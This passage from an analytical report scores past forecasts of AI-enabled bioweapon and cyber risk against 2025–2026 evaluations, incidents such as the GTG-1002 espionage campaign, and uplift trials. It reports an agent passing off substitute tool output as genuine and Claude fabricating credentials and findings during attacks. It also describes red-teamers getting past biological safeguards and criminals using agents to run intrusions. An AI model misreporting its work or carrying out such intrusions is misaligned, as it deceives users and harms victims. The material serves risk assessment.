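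SecureBio's staff found a clearer improvement in tasks that depend on searching the literature. They chose ten very hard questions that o3 usually got wrong and on which browsing was likely to help. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. This shows that browsing helped, but because the questions were selected this way, the result is weak evidence of a general improvement in biology. The staff also gave the agent 15 of the hardest VCT questions, and it failed them all, as o3 had.

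The agent was unreliable in ways that would matter to an attacker. When it could not install a tool for designing proteins, it wrote its own substitutes and presented their output as the tool's. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because they already had laboratory experience and judgment. Its mistakes could still lead someone with some experience to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

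That finding was more cautious than the threshold requires, because the threshold is about novices. The experts thought that an inexperienced user would still need practical skill and that the main danger was a resourceful, persistent novice. Their view helps explain why OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence.

OpenAI gave novices with scientific training outside biology two one-hour quizzes on making a biological agent, one with search engines and one with ChatGPT agent. For anthrax, they averaged 37.8% without ChatGPT agent and 36.9% with it. For abrin, a plant toxin, they averaged 44.7% without it and 50.5% with it. OpenAI found no large effect and had too few participants to detect a smaller one.

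The participants used the version with safeguards, which is supposed to withhold this information. Their quiz results suggest that the safeguards worked, or at least that these people did not get round them in an hour. The results do not measure what the model would have told the same people without safeguards, so although they look like another null result, they do not show that OpenAI's "High" label was a false alarm.

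### Researchers who gave other dates

Some researchers thought the companies were late to judge their models close to biological thresholds. Brent and McKelvey had claimed, based on Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that models could already guide someone to a biological weapon. If they were right, models had this capability before Opus 4 and before the period Amodei had forecast, so his forecast was too late.

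They reached this conclusion by breaking the work into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out technical procedures, and checking whether a model could describe each one. They treated an accurate description as sufficient, but Peppin and colleagues wanted evidence of success at later stages. Anthropic's threshold is closer to that stricter standard. Its trial of Opus 4 is a reason to prefer the stricter standard, because participants had a stronger model and two days but still made mistakes that would have ruined their plans.

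In March 2025, the US National Academies reported a more limited finding, about biological design tools rather than chatbots. They found that these tools could design simpler things, such as toxins, but that none could design an entirely new virus, partly because there was too little data to learn from. This supports the "not yet" explanation for Matheny's warning about engineered pathogens, but does not address whether a chatbot could help a beginner obtain an existing virus.

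In a forecasting study that summer, experts underestimated AI progress rather than exaggerating it. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked specialists in biosecurity and biology when a model would match a team of top virologists on the VCT, and most expected this after 2030. The institute then tested recent models with SecureBio's help and found that o3, released in April 2025, had already done it.

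According to Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons*, the experts had also estimated that such a model would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and thought that safeguards could bring it nearly back to 0.3%. So they regarded the VCT result as an important sign of danger, and had expected it at least five years later than it came.

This counts against the idea that people who worry about AI and biology always give dates that are too early. The experts were wrong in their forecast about the test, but that is weaker evidence that they underestimated the danger itself. They had to guess in advance how much a test score would matter, and once o3 had the score, they might have decided either that the test was easier than they had thought or that the danger was greater.

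### How the dates compare

Amodei testified on 25 July 2023, so his period of two to three years began on 25 July 2025. Opus 4 came out about two months before that date, ChatGPT agent eight days before it, and Deep Think about a week after it.

The table compares each warning with the first judgment by a developer that resembles what the warning described. In the verdicts, "early" means the judgment came before the period in the warning, and "late" means it came after.

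| Warning | Period | First matching judgment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023: models will be able to fill in all the missing pieces | July 2025 to July 2026 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 (precautionary) | Early by two months, but by a lower standard |
| Anthropic, July 2023: risks may be "actualized" | July 2025 to July 2026 | Claude Opus 4, if "actualized" means capability; none if it means harm | Not comparable without choosing a meaning |
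| Alstott, September 2023: existing models can assist attacks | Already | Claude Opus 4, 20 months later (precautionary) | Late |
| Anthropic, October 2024: models might pose real risks | About October 2025 to October 2026 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 (precautionary) | Early by about five months |
| OpenAI, February 2025: models will cross the high threshold | "In the near future" | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 (precautionary) | On time |
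| OpenAI, June 2025: upcoming models will be High | The next models | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 (precautionary) | On time |
| Matheny, Sandbrink, and Carter and colleagues, 2023 | None, or "soon" | None needed | Not comparable |

OpenAI's two forecasts were the easiest to get right because the company was predicting its own decision, only a few months ahead, about models it was already building. Amodei made his forecast two years in advance, so his accuracy about the date is more impressive.

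But people who used Opus 4 without safeguards still left critical gaps in their plans, so the model did not supply all the missing pieces. Anthropic's threshold requires only significant help, and the company could not confirm that Opus 4 met even that lower standard. The forecast was still unresolved in May 2025, with over a year left in the period it covered.

It is fairer to credit Amodei with predicting when the concern would arise, and to wait for better tests before crediting him with predicting the capability. A more generous reading would count his forecast as fulfilled, because he predicted "a substantial risk" that models would have this ability, and a developer that cannot rule out a danger is also reporting a risk. But a company can become uncertain simply because its tests are poor, so on this reading a good score on a saturated quiz would be enough to fulfill the forecast.

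Unless Alstott meant only minor help, his claim about the models of 2023 conflicts with what the two companies with the best access to leading models thought in 2025. In March, after another year and a half of progress, Anthropic still thought its models could not reliably guide a novice, and in April OpenAI thought its own were not capable enough to pose severe risks.

### The companies that warned also did the judging

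Anthropic warned in 2023 that models would become dangerous within a certain time. It then defined "dangerous", designed most of the tests, chose the passing scores and, at about the time it had predicted, announced that it could not rule the danger out. Because Anthropic judged its own prediction, the announcement is weak evidence that the prediction was right. The same objection applies to OpenAI, whose leaders can approve or reject its internal safety group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees those leaders.

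The details of the Opus 4 decision make the objection harder to dismiss. Anthropic treated the model as past the threshold even though the uplift in the trial was within the range it had called acceptable. It could do so because "cannot rule out" leaves a great deal to judgment. The same freedom to be more cautious than its own rule lets the company choose when to treat the threshold as crossed.

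A company could have reasons to judge its own model either dangerous or safe. Judging it dangerous makes earlier warnings look wise, makes the product sound powerful and supports the case for regulation that smaller rivals may find harder to meet. Judging it safe saves money, avoids annoying customers with refusals and lets the company release the product sooner. The stronger safeguards also have to exist before a company can use them. On 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees who might steal the model. The company called this a minor revision. The change shows that Anthropic was still revising what ASL-3 required just before applying it for the first time, though it does not show that the judgment about biology was wrong.

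Two companies reached similar judgments within two months of each other, but their agreement is less reassuring because they did not work entirely independently. Both defined thresholds in terms of help for people with basic training, and both relied on SecureBio's questions, which the leading developers share through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. A flaw in those questions could mislead both companies.

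Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a recent trial of what a person could do with a model without safeguards for only one of the seven developers it covers, Anthropic. The other six include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. For biology, the comparison between when warnings were issued and when the capabilities appeared therefore relies heavily on a few groups of 8 to 10 people.

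Outsiders could not repeat that trial or inspect all of its results. Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and scores because they could help an attacker, though it gives its complete assessment to its outside testers. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy leaves the public dependent on the company's summary. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion about Opus 4 at all, and whether tests of this kind provide evidence about amateurs making bioweapons.

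Outside testers confirmed part of the developers' assessment. The VCT's creators, who had no product to sell, found that models from several companies had outperformed virologists on practical questions. SecureBio's specialists found that ChatGPT agent had some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. In Anthropic's trial, Deloitte graded the plans instead of Anthropic.

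Government testers mostly examined the models' safeguards rather than their capabilities. Before the release of ChatGPT agent, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tried to get past OpenAI's biological safeguards. The British team found seven attacks that worked across many kinds of dangerous request, and OpenAI says it fixed them all. The tests showed that a determined expert could sometimes reach the unguarded model, but they did not show how much a novice would gain from it. Neither company's system card reports that an outside tester found its model to be past the threshold.

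Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Chow that industry should not regulate itself in this way, and that developers should have to submit new models for evaluation before releasing them. An evaluator that had not issued the warnings and had no product to launch could still make mistakes, but it would have less reason to err in a particular direction. Its judgment of when the capability arrived would therefore be more credible than that of the company that had predicted it.

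## AI-driven intrusions and vulnerability discovery in 2025 and 2026

By November 2026, attackers had used AI to carry out most of the steps in real break-ins, and models had found thousands of flaws that software makers did not know about. Of the five claims in the cyber warnings of 2022 to 2024, the three about novices, automated intrusion and unknown flaws came true, at least in part, within periods forecasters had given. The other two, about phishing and ransomware, may also be true, but the forecasters never said what measurement would settle them.

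### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and extort the victims. In about a month, the thefts may have affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data, rather than locking files as ransomware does, and usually demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

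Claude worked inside the victims' networks, helped decide which data to take and analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. Anthropic did not estimate Claude's share of the work and later wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop".

The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reported that a criminal with "only basic coding skills" had sold ransomware written by AI. The case fits the table in the NCSC's January 2024 assessment, where the agency predicted that novices would make moderate gains in attack tools, but it does not fit the text, where the agency expected only capable attackers to gain.

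### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a more automated operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be Chinese state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

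Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few points, for example to approve an attack after Claude had scouted a target, or to decide which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

The percentage depends on what one counts. At the midpoints of those ranges, the operator did about 4% of the work by time, yet the attack would not have gone ahead without the operator's approval. Anthropic could see only the work that went through Claude, so if the group also used other tools, the model's share of the whole operation was smaller.

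Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, much as RAND's volunteers had to check their chatbot's facts in 2023. Anthropic called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported doubts about the 90% figure. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details credible, including the AI's invented findings and low success rate, but thought Anthropic had probably overstated parts of the story. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen saw "advanced automation" under human direction and said existing scripts could achieve similar efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia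 and NYU, called the attacks "trivial" but thought it was new for an AI to coordinate so much of them.

Mitrokotsa's objection is the most serious one, because it is about uplift. State hackers had automated parts of their work for years, and Anthropic did not compare GTG-1002 with a similar group that had only ordinary scripts. So the case shows that a model can run most of an intrusion, but not how much using one helped the group. Whether the model did 90% or 60% of the work hardly matters for scoring the forecasts, because the UK government had said that AI was unlikely to "fully" automate hacking by 2025, and nobody claims that GTG-1002 did that.

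### From one group to many

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers more ordinary attackers, using 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these attackers used AI to prepare for attacks rather than to carry them out. The users of 560 accounts, about two thirds of the total, had used Claude to develop malware, while the users of only 54 had used it to move through a network after breaking in.

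Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on who the attacker was, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also selected accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample cannot show how common AI use is among attackers in general.

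The study also casts doubt on the NCSC's boldest claim, that AI would not help novices move through a network before January 2026. Guru and colleagues saw more low-skilled and mid-skilled attackers using models in live operations, and an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score. These findings do not refute the claim, because nobody compared these attackers with similarly skilled ones who had no model.

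Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that GTG-1002's methods had spread to "every class of actors" the company investigated. One case was a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Others involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. In about 34 hours, one of them took login data belonging to more than 40 organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. At an airline, attackers reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

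These operations seriously harmed their victims. They are the cases Anthropic found most notable, and it says they are not typical. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant reported in November that some attackers now leave entire phases of a break-in to AI agents. In at least one case, an agent built a working attack from a new patch without human help. That case automated only one stage of a break-in and involved a flaw that was already public, but it supports the NCSC's judgement that AI was highly likely to make it harder for organisations to install fixes before attackers struck.

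Agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing also broke into outside organisations in 2026. No attacker was directing the agents, so the break-ins show that they had the capability but are not examples of misuse.

### Flaws that nobody had reported

In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent built to search for vulnerabilities, had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before the affected version was officially released. By August 2025 Google had announced 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software.

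That same month DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Teams had built systems that searched large programs for flaws and repaired them without human help. The systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted, and patched 43. These results are the better measure of skill, since the organisers knew how many planted flaws there were to find. The systems also found 18 real flaws, which are better evidence for the old warnings because those warnings were about flaws in real software.

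Anthropic reported much larger numbers in April 2026, when it announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of zero-days, including some in "every major operating system and every major web browser". The company withheld the model from general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to about 50 partners who maintain important software.

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real. Of these, 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them, so it had overrated the severity of nearly a third of the confirmed flaws.

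Mozilla's results are more useful for dating the capability. Its developers found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as they had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison is close to a proper test of the not-yet explanation because successive models searched nearly the same software. The evidence would be stronger if Mozilla had also reported how long it ran each model, since a longer search finds more vulnerabilities.

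#### Doubts about the counts

Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

The patching figures have improved only slightly since then. Openwall (2026) quoted Anthropic's public dashboard as listing 1,596 disclosed flaws on 22 May, 97 of them patched. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 disclosed flaws, 629 of them patched. The patched share had roughly doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws had nearly tripled.

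A week later, the security company VulnCheck published *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found that Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings in total but marked only 217 as fixed, a much lower figure than the dashboard's. Another 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity did this work, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

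Slow patching and false reports are separate criticisms. Slow patching is a problem for everyone who uses the software, but it is little evidence of whether the model can find flaws. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down. False reports are more relevant to the model's ability. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. That is a much higher share than the one in ten that Anthropic's checkers had rejected in May, but the samples differ. The checkers looked only at flaws rated high or critical, and the scanner behind the curl reports left more of the checking to maintainers.

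Even if curl's experience were typical, several thousand of the open-source findings would be real. Other developers had similar results. In October 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The 6 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that the model found 2,300 possible flaws, reproduced 1,700 of them and produced 948 working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 an exploit. Hacking contests have paid $20,000 for an exploit of the same kind. A working exploit is stronger evidence than a report because it leaves little doubt that the flaw is real.

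Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic claimed another improvement in finding flaws when it released Mythos 5.2.

#### Who is using the flaws

Nearly all of these discoveries came from people trying to fix software. The warnings were about attackers, and there is much less evidence that attackers have used AI to find unknown flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public register of known flaws to Anthropic and could identify only two that anyone had exploited. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 and credited AI for the volume. Only one was already under attack, according to the 23 October edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). In its September report, Anthropic found no attackers using Mythos-class models for cyber operations.

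CyberScoop describes one case in that report as "an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates", so some attackers are trying to build exploits with AI. But an exploit can target a flaw that is already public, so an exploit alone doesn't show that AI discovered a vulnerability.

The low count of known attacks may also miss some that have not been discovered. In November, according to Help Net Security, Google revealed that a suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting a flaw in VMware's vCenter software for more than two months before a fix existed. If attackers had begun finding such flaws with AI in the summer of 2026, the public might not know yet. The capability described in this claim clearly exists now, but no one can yet give a date for any resulting harm.

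### What official bodies and developers judged

The NCSC renewed its forecast on 7 May 2025 in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It kept its earlier headline with slight changes, saying that AI would almost certainly lead to more frequent and more intense threats. It was more specific this time about the biggest change, which it said was highly likely to come from AI that helps people find and exploit flaws. It also said that skilled attackers who could adapt or build their own models were highly likely to use AI to get better at finding zero-days by 2027.

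The NCSC also judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027", and that skilled people would have to stay involved. "Unlikely" means a 25% to 35% chance on the Probability Yardstick. Only four months later, GTG-1002 seemed to come close to contradicting this forecast, though people did stay involved, as the NCSC had said they would. The forecast has not expired, and its end date is ambiguous in the same way as that of the government's forecast "to 2025", since "to 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year.

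The 2024 assessment assumed no significant breakthrough in AI. The 2025 assessment drops that assumption and warns that "technical surprise is likely". This is more honest about the uncertainty, and it means that if fully automated attacks become common in 2026, the NCSC cannot excuse its forecast by citing an unexpected breakthrough.

The NCSC also judged that, in the near term, only highly capable states could use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. That judgement has held up poorly, since by September 2026 Anthropic was describing individual criminals using teams of AI agents to run campaigns against many victims. The NCSC could argue that these campaigns were not "advanced", a word it did not define.

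OpenAI's judgements changed faster. In April 2025 it still thought none of its models could pose severe risks in cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. These definitions closely match the old warnings about automated intrusion and unknown flaws.

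On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, a classification that the model's system card describes as precautionary. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra as its first model at that level. The company went from "not yet" to its highest level in about 17 months.

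Between those two judgments, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a multi-step attack. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges from start to finish. The result matters because earlier models had failed the test, which was designed by a government body with no product to sell. A simulation is still easier to attack than a company whose staff may notice and respond, so the result shows when a model could complete such an attack in a test, but not that it could succeed against real defenders.

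### Did ransomware get worse?

Official figures on ransomware are mixed. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 2,825 ransomware complaints in 2023 and 3,156 in 2024, a rise of about 12%, but the losses victims reported fell from $59.6 million to $12.5 million. In Britain, the government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey estimated that ransomware had affected under 0.5% of businesses in its 2024 edition and 1% in its 2025 edition.

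These figures support the forecast if it was about the number of attacks, but the American figures count against it if it was about losses. The American figures are a poor measure of losses because they leave out lost business and the cost of repairs, and many victims never report an attack. One very large payment, reported or not, can also change a year's total.

None of these figures separates attacks in which criminals used AI from other attacks, so they cannot show whether AI contributed to the rise. They cover only the early part of the NCSC's two-year window, but later totals would have the same problem unless they made that distinction.

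Ransomware figures can also exclude the harm that the forecasts were about. The extortionist of August 2025 used AI at every stage and demanded large ransoms but locked no files, so a strict count of ransomware would leave out the clearest example of AI-driven extortion that year.

### Scoring the five claims

The table lists each claim as met in the window, met late, not met or not resolvable. A few claims need more than one verdict because forecasters gave different dates for them.

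| Claim | Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better phishing | Growing to January 2026 (NCSC) | Not resolvable | Attackers used AI for phishing, but the NCSC set no measure of how many more people it should fool |
| Easier entry for novices | Already in January 2023 (Check Point Research) | Met late | The first well-described case in this section dates from August 2025 |
| Easier entry for novices | To January 2026 (NCSC) | Met in the window | A criminal with basic coding skills sold AI-written ransomware |
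| More and worse ransomware | To 2025 (UK government); to January 2026 (NCSC) | Not resolvable | Official counts do not separate attacks that used AI |
| Automated intrusion | Likely by December 2027 (Aksela and colleagues) | Met in the window for most of the work; still open for whole campaigns | In GTG-1002's operation people chose targets and approved key steps |
| Discovery of unknown flaws | Possibly by December 2027 (Aksela and colleagues) | Met in the window | Big Sleep, the AI Cyber Challenge and Mythos Preview all found real ones |

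The verdicts on novices are the least certain because they rest on Anthropic's description of a criminal's skills, and nobody knows what that person could have done with only a search engine and a ready-made kit from another criminal. The UK government had made a similar forecast "to 2025". If that period ended in April 2025, 18 months after publication, the ransomware case became public a few months after it ended.

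Security professionals ran the Check Point experiment in which ChatGPT produced every stage of an infection, and they knew what to ask for and how to tell whether the answers worked. The experiment therefore did not show that people without those skills could attack "effortlessly", as Check Point had claimed. The word "effortlessly" was wrong as well as premature, because even in 2025 the operators behind GTG-1002 had to check much of their model's output.

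The UK government's forecast that AI was unlikely to automate hacking fully by 2025 was correct. The NCSC's forecast that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025 was probably correct too. Google announced Big Sleep's first discovery in 2024, which shows that the underlying ability was beginning to appear, but the NCSC's forecast was about attackers. The NCSC's assumption that there would be no breakthrough for two years also held, on most readings of "breakthrough". Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, about three months after that period ended.

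Amodei's Senate testimony is harder to judge. He listed cybersecurity among the fields in which people might misuse AI "on a grand scale" within two to three years. By July 2026, three years after the hearing, attackers had used Claude against governments, an airline and many companies. These attacks fit his warning if he meant data theft, but not if he meant power cuts or collapsing banks, and his wording leaves this unclear.

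### Does "premature" fit cyber better than biology?

A warning can be called premature only if it was right about the danger itself, which can now be shown in cybersecurity. AI has helped attackers break into networks, as predicted, in named operations with victims. In biology, the best evidence from 2025 was a set of written plans, all of which contained mistakes that would have ruined them. A sceptic can still argue that the biological warnings were wrong about how a chatbot would lead to an attack, but several cases count against the same argument about automated intrusion.

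Cyber is easier to check partly because the whole attack takes place in software. A model that writes a working exploit has completed a step of the attack, and evaluators can run the exploit to see whether it works. When a model explains a laboratory procedure, someone still has to carry it out, which may take months of practice. There are also far more cyberattackers, and they leave records on the AI company's servers, so a new capability shows up in real cases sooner.

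It is harder to show that the dates were too early. Check Point's warning is the best example of a premature one, but most of the dated cyber forecasts were not early. The Finnish forecast allowed until December 2027, and much of what it described had happened by September 2025. The British forecasts of "not yet" for the most advanced uses were correct.

The evidence from cyber supports the not-yet explanation, at least for intrusion and the discovery of flaws. Earlier models failed tests that later ones passed, and attackers began to hand whole operations to AI once models could run them. The explanation has not been tested in the same way for a cyber catastrophe, such as an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. By late 2026 models could find flaws in every major operating system, and no such attack had followed. Anyone who still expects one has to explain the delay by something other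 than models' inability to find flaws, such as restricted access to the best models, faster patching or attackers who would rather make money.

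## Tests in 2026 of whether crossing a biological threshold meant real danger

When Anthropic and OpenAI judged their models close to biological thresholds in 2025, they relied on written plans, question sets and expert opinion. None of these measures what a beginner with a chatbot can do in a laboratory. A trial of 153 novices tested this in the summer of 2025, with results published in February 2026. Novices with chatbots completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than those with only the internet. But the trial used mid-2025 chatbots, and nobody has published a similar trial of the much stronger 2026 models.

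### Novices in the laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked alone and had safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used a chatbot, and the researchers had registered their main measure in advance.

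The models included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had begun treating as past its threshold five weeks before the trial started. They ran without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. Most participants were undergraduates, and about four in five came from science or engineering, so they resembled the people with "basic technical backgrounds" described in Anthropic's threshold. No earlier public study had come as close to testing Anthropic's judgment about the model.

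The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

With so few successes, the result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the chatbot group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would finish. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

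Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability under their statistical model) of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis post hoc, because low completion rates had weakened the planned comparison, so it deserves less weight. But the chatbot group also did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance, and the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the chatbot group reached the step.

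So the chatbots probably helped a little, and a very large effect is unlikely. The estimate of 1.4 times is well below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had called acceptable in its trial of Opus 4, and the top of the interval is just under 2.8. The comparison is imperfect because scoring a written plan is different from measuring a person's success in the laboratory.

Subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) had expected more people to finish, predicting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the chatbot group. Experts that summer had underestimated models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) but overestimated how much the models would help people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would double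 if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, which is far more than the models of 2025 gave.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory and obtain materials, which Active Site supplied to the participants. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for advice, none of which the participants could do.

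### Good advice or bad hands?

The novices may have lacked the manual skill to use good advice, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about tacit knowledge would predict, or the advice may have been bad. If the advice was bad, better models could change the result. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

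Researchers from SecureBio and RAND read the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and the right way to join them, which a chatbot ought to be good at.

The trial had counted 56 people in the chatbot group as choosing correctly because they had requested the right materials. Many of them had also requested wrong ones, and then used those. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and four more had the right pieces but the wrong way to join them. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 did. The success rate for the manual part was therefore about 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

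This weakens the case that poor manual skill was the main obstacle, but more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed. Those who found the right combination may also have been the most able, so the others might have failed in the laboratory even with perfect advice. Bad advice also can't explain all the failures, since by the trial's original, looser count, people without chatbots requested the correct materials about as often as people with chatbots.

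Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes the mid-2025 models made, and that they handle badly worded questions better. This is the kind of evidence the not-yet explanation needs, because it compares older and newer models on a step that had stopped people. The evidence would be stronger if beginners had then used the newer models in a laboratory.

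Other SecureBio scientists dispute how much inexperience protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people apply the term "tacit knowledge" to skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn to handle basic equipment in days with supervision or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills.

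The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and recognizing healthy cells by sight. But fewer than one in ten people in either group completed all three core tasks. A beginner who can learn one basic skill in a few weeks may therefore still fail at a project that needs several.

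### Novices who outscored experts

In the same month as the trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported what looks like the opposite result. Novices tried to solve hard biology problems at a computer ("in silico"), with or without AI models. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on written questions for two months, alternating between the two conditions so that each person's results with and without AI could be compared. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

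Across eight sets of tasks, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers with and without model access. That ratio rose roughly fourfold, from one right answer for every 19 wrong ones to one for about every five.

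The effect varied a good deal between tasks:

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One biology programming task | 16.7% | 77.8% | No comparison |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | No comparison |

Long-Form Virology was the only set on which models did not help. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, models help largely by finding information and are much less useful to people who already have it. The result is shaky because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

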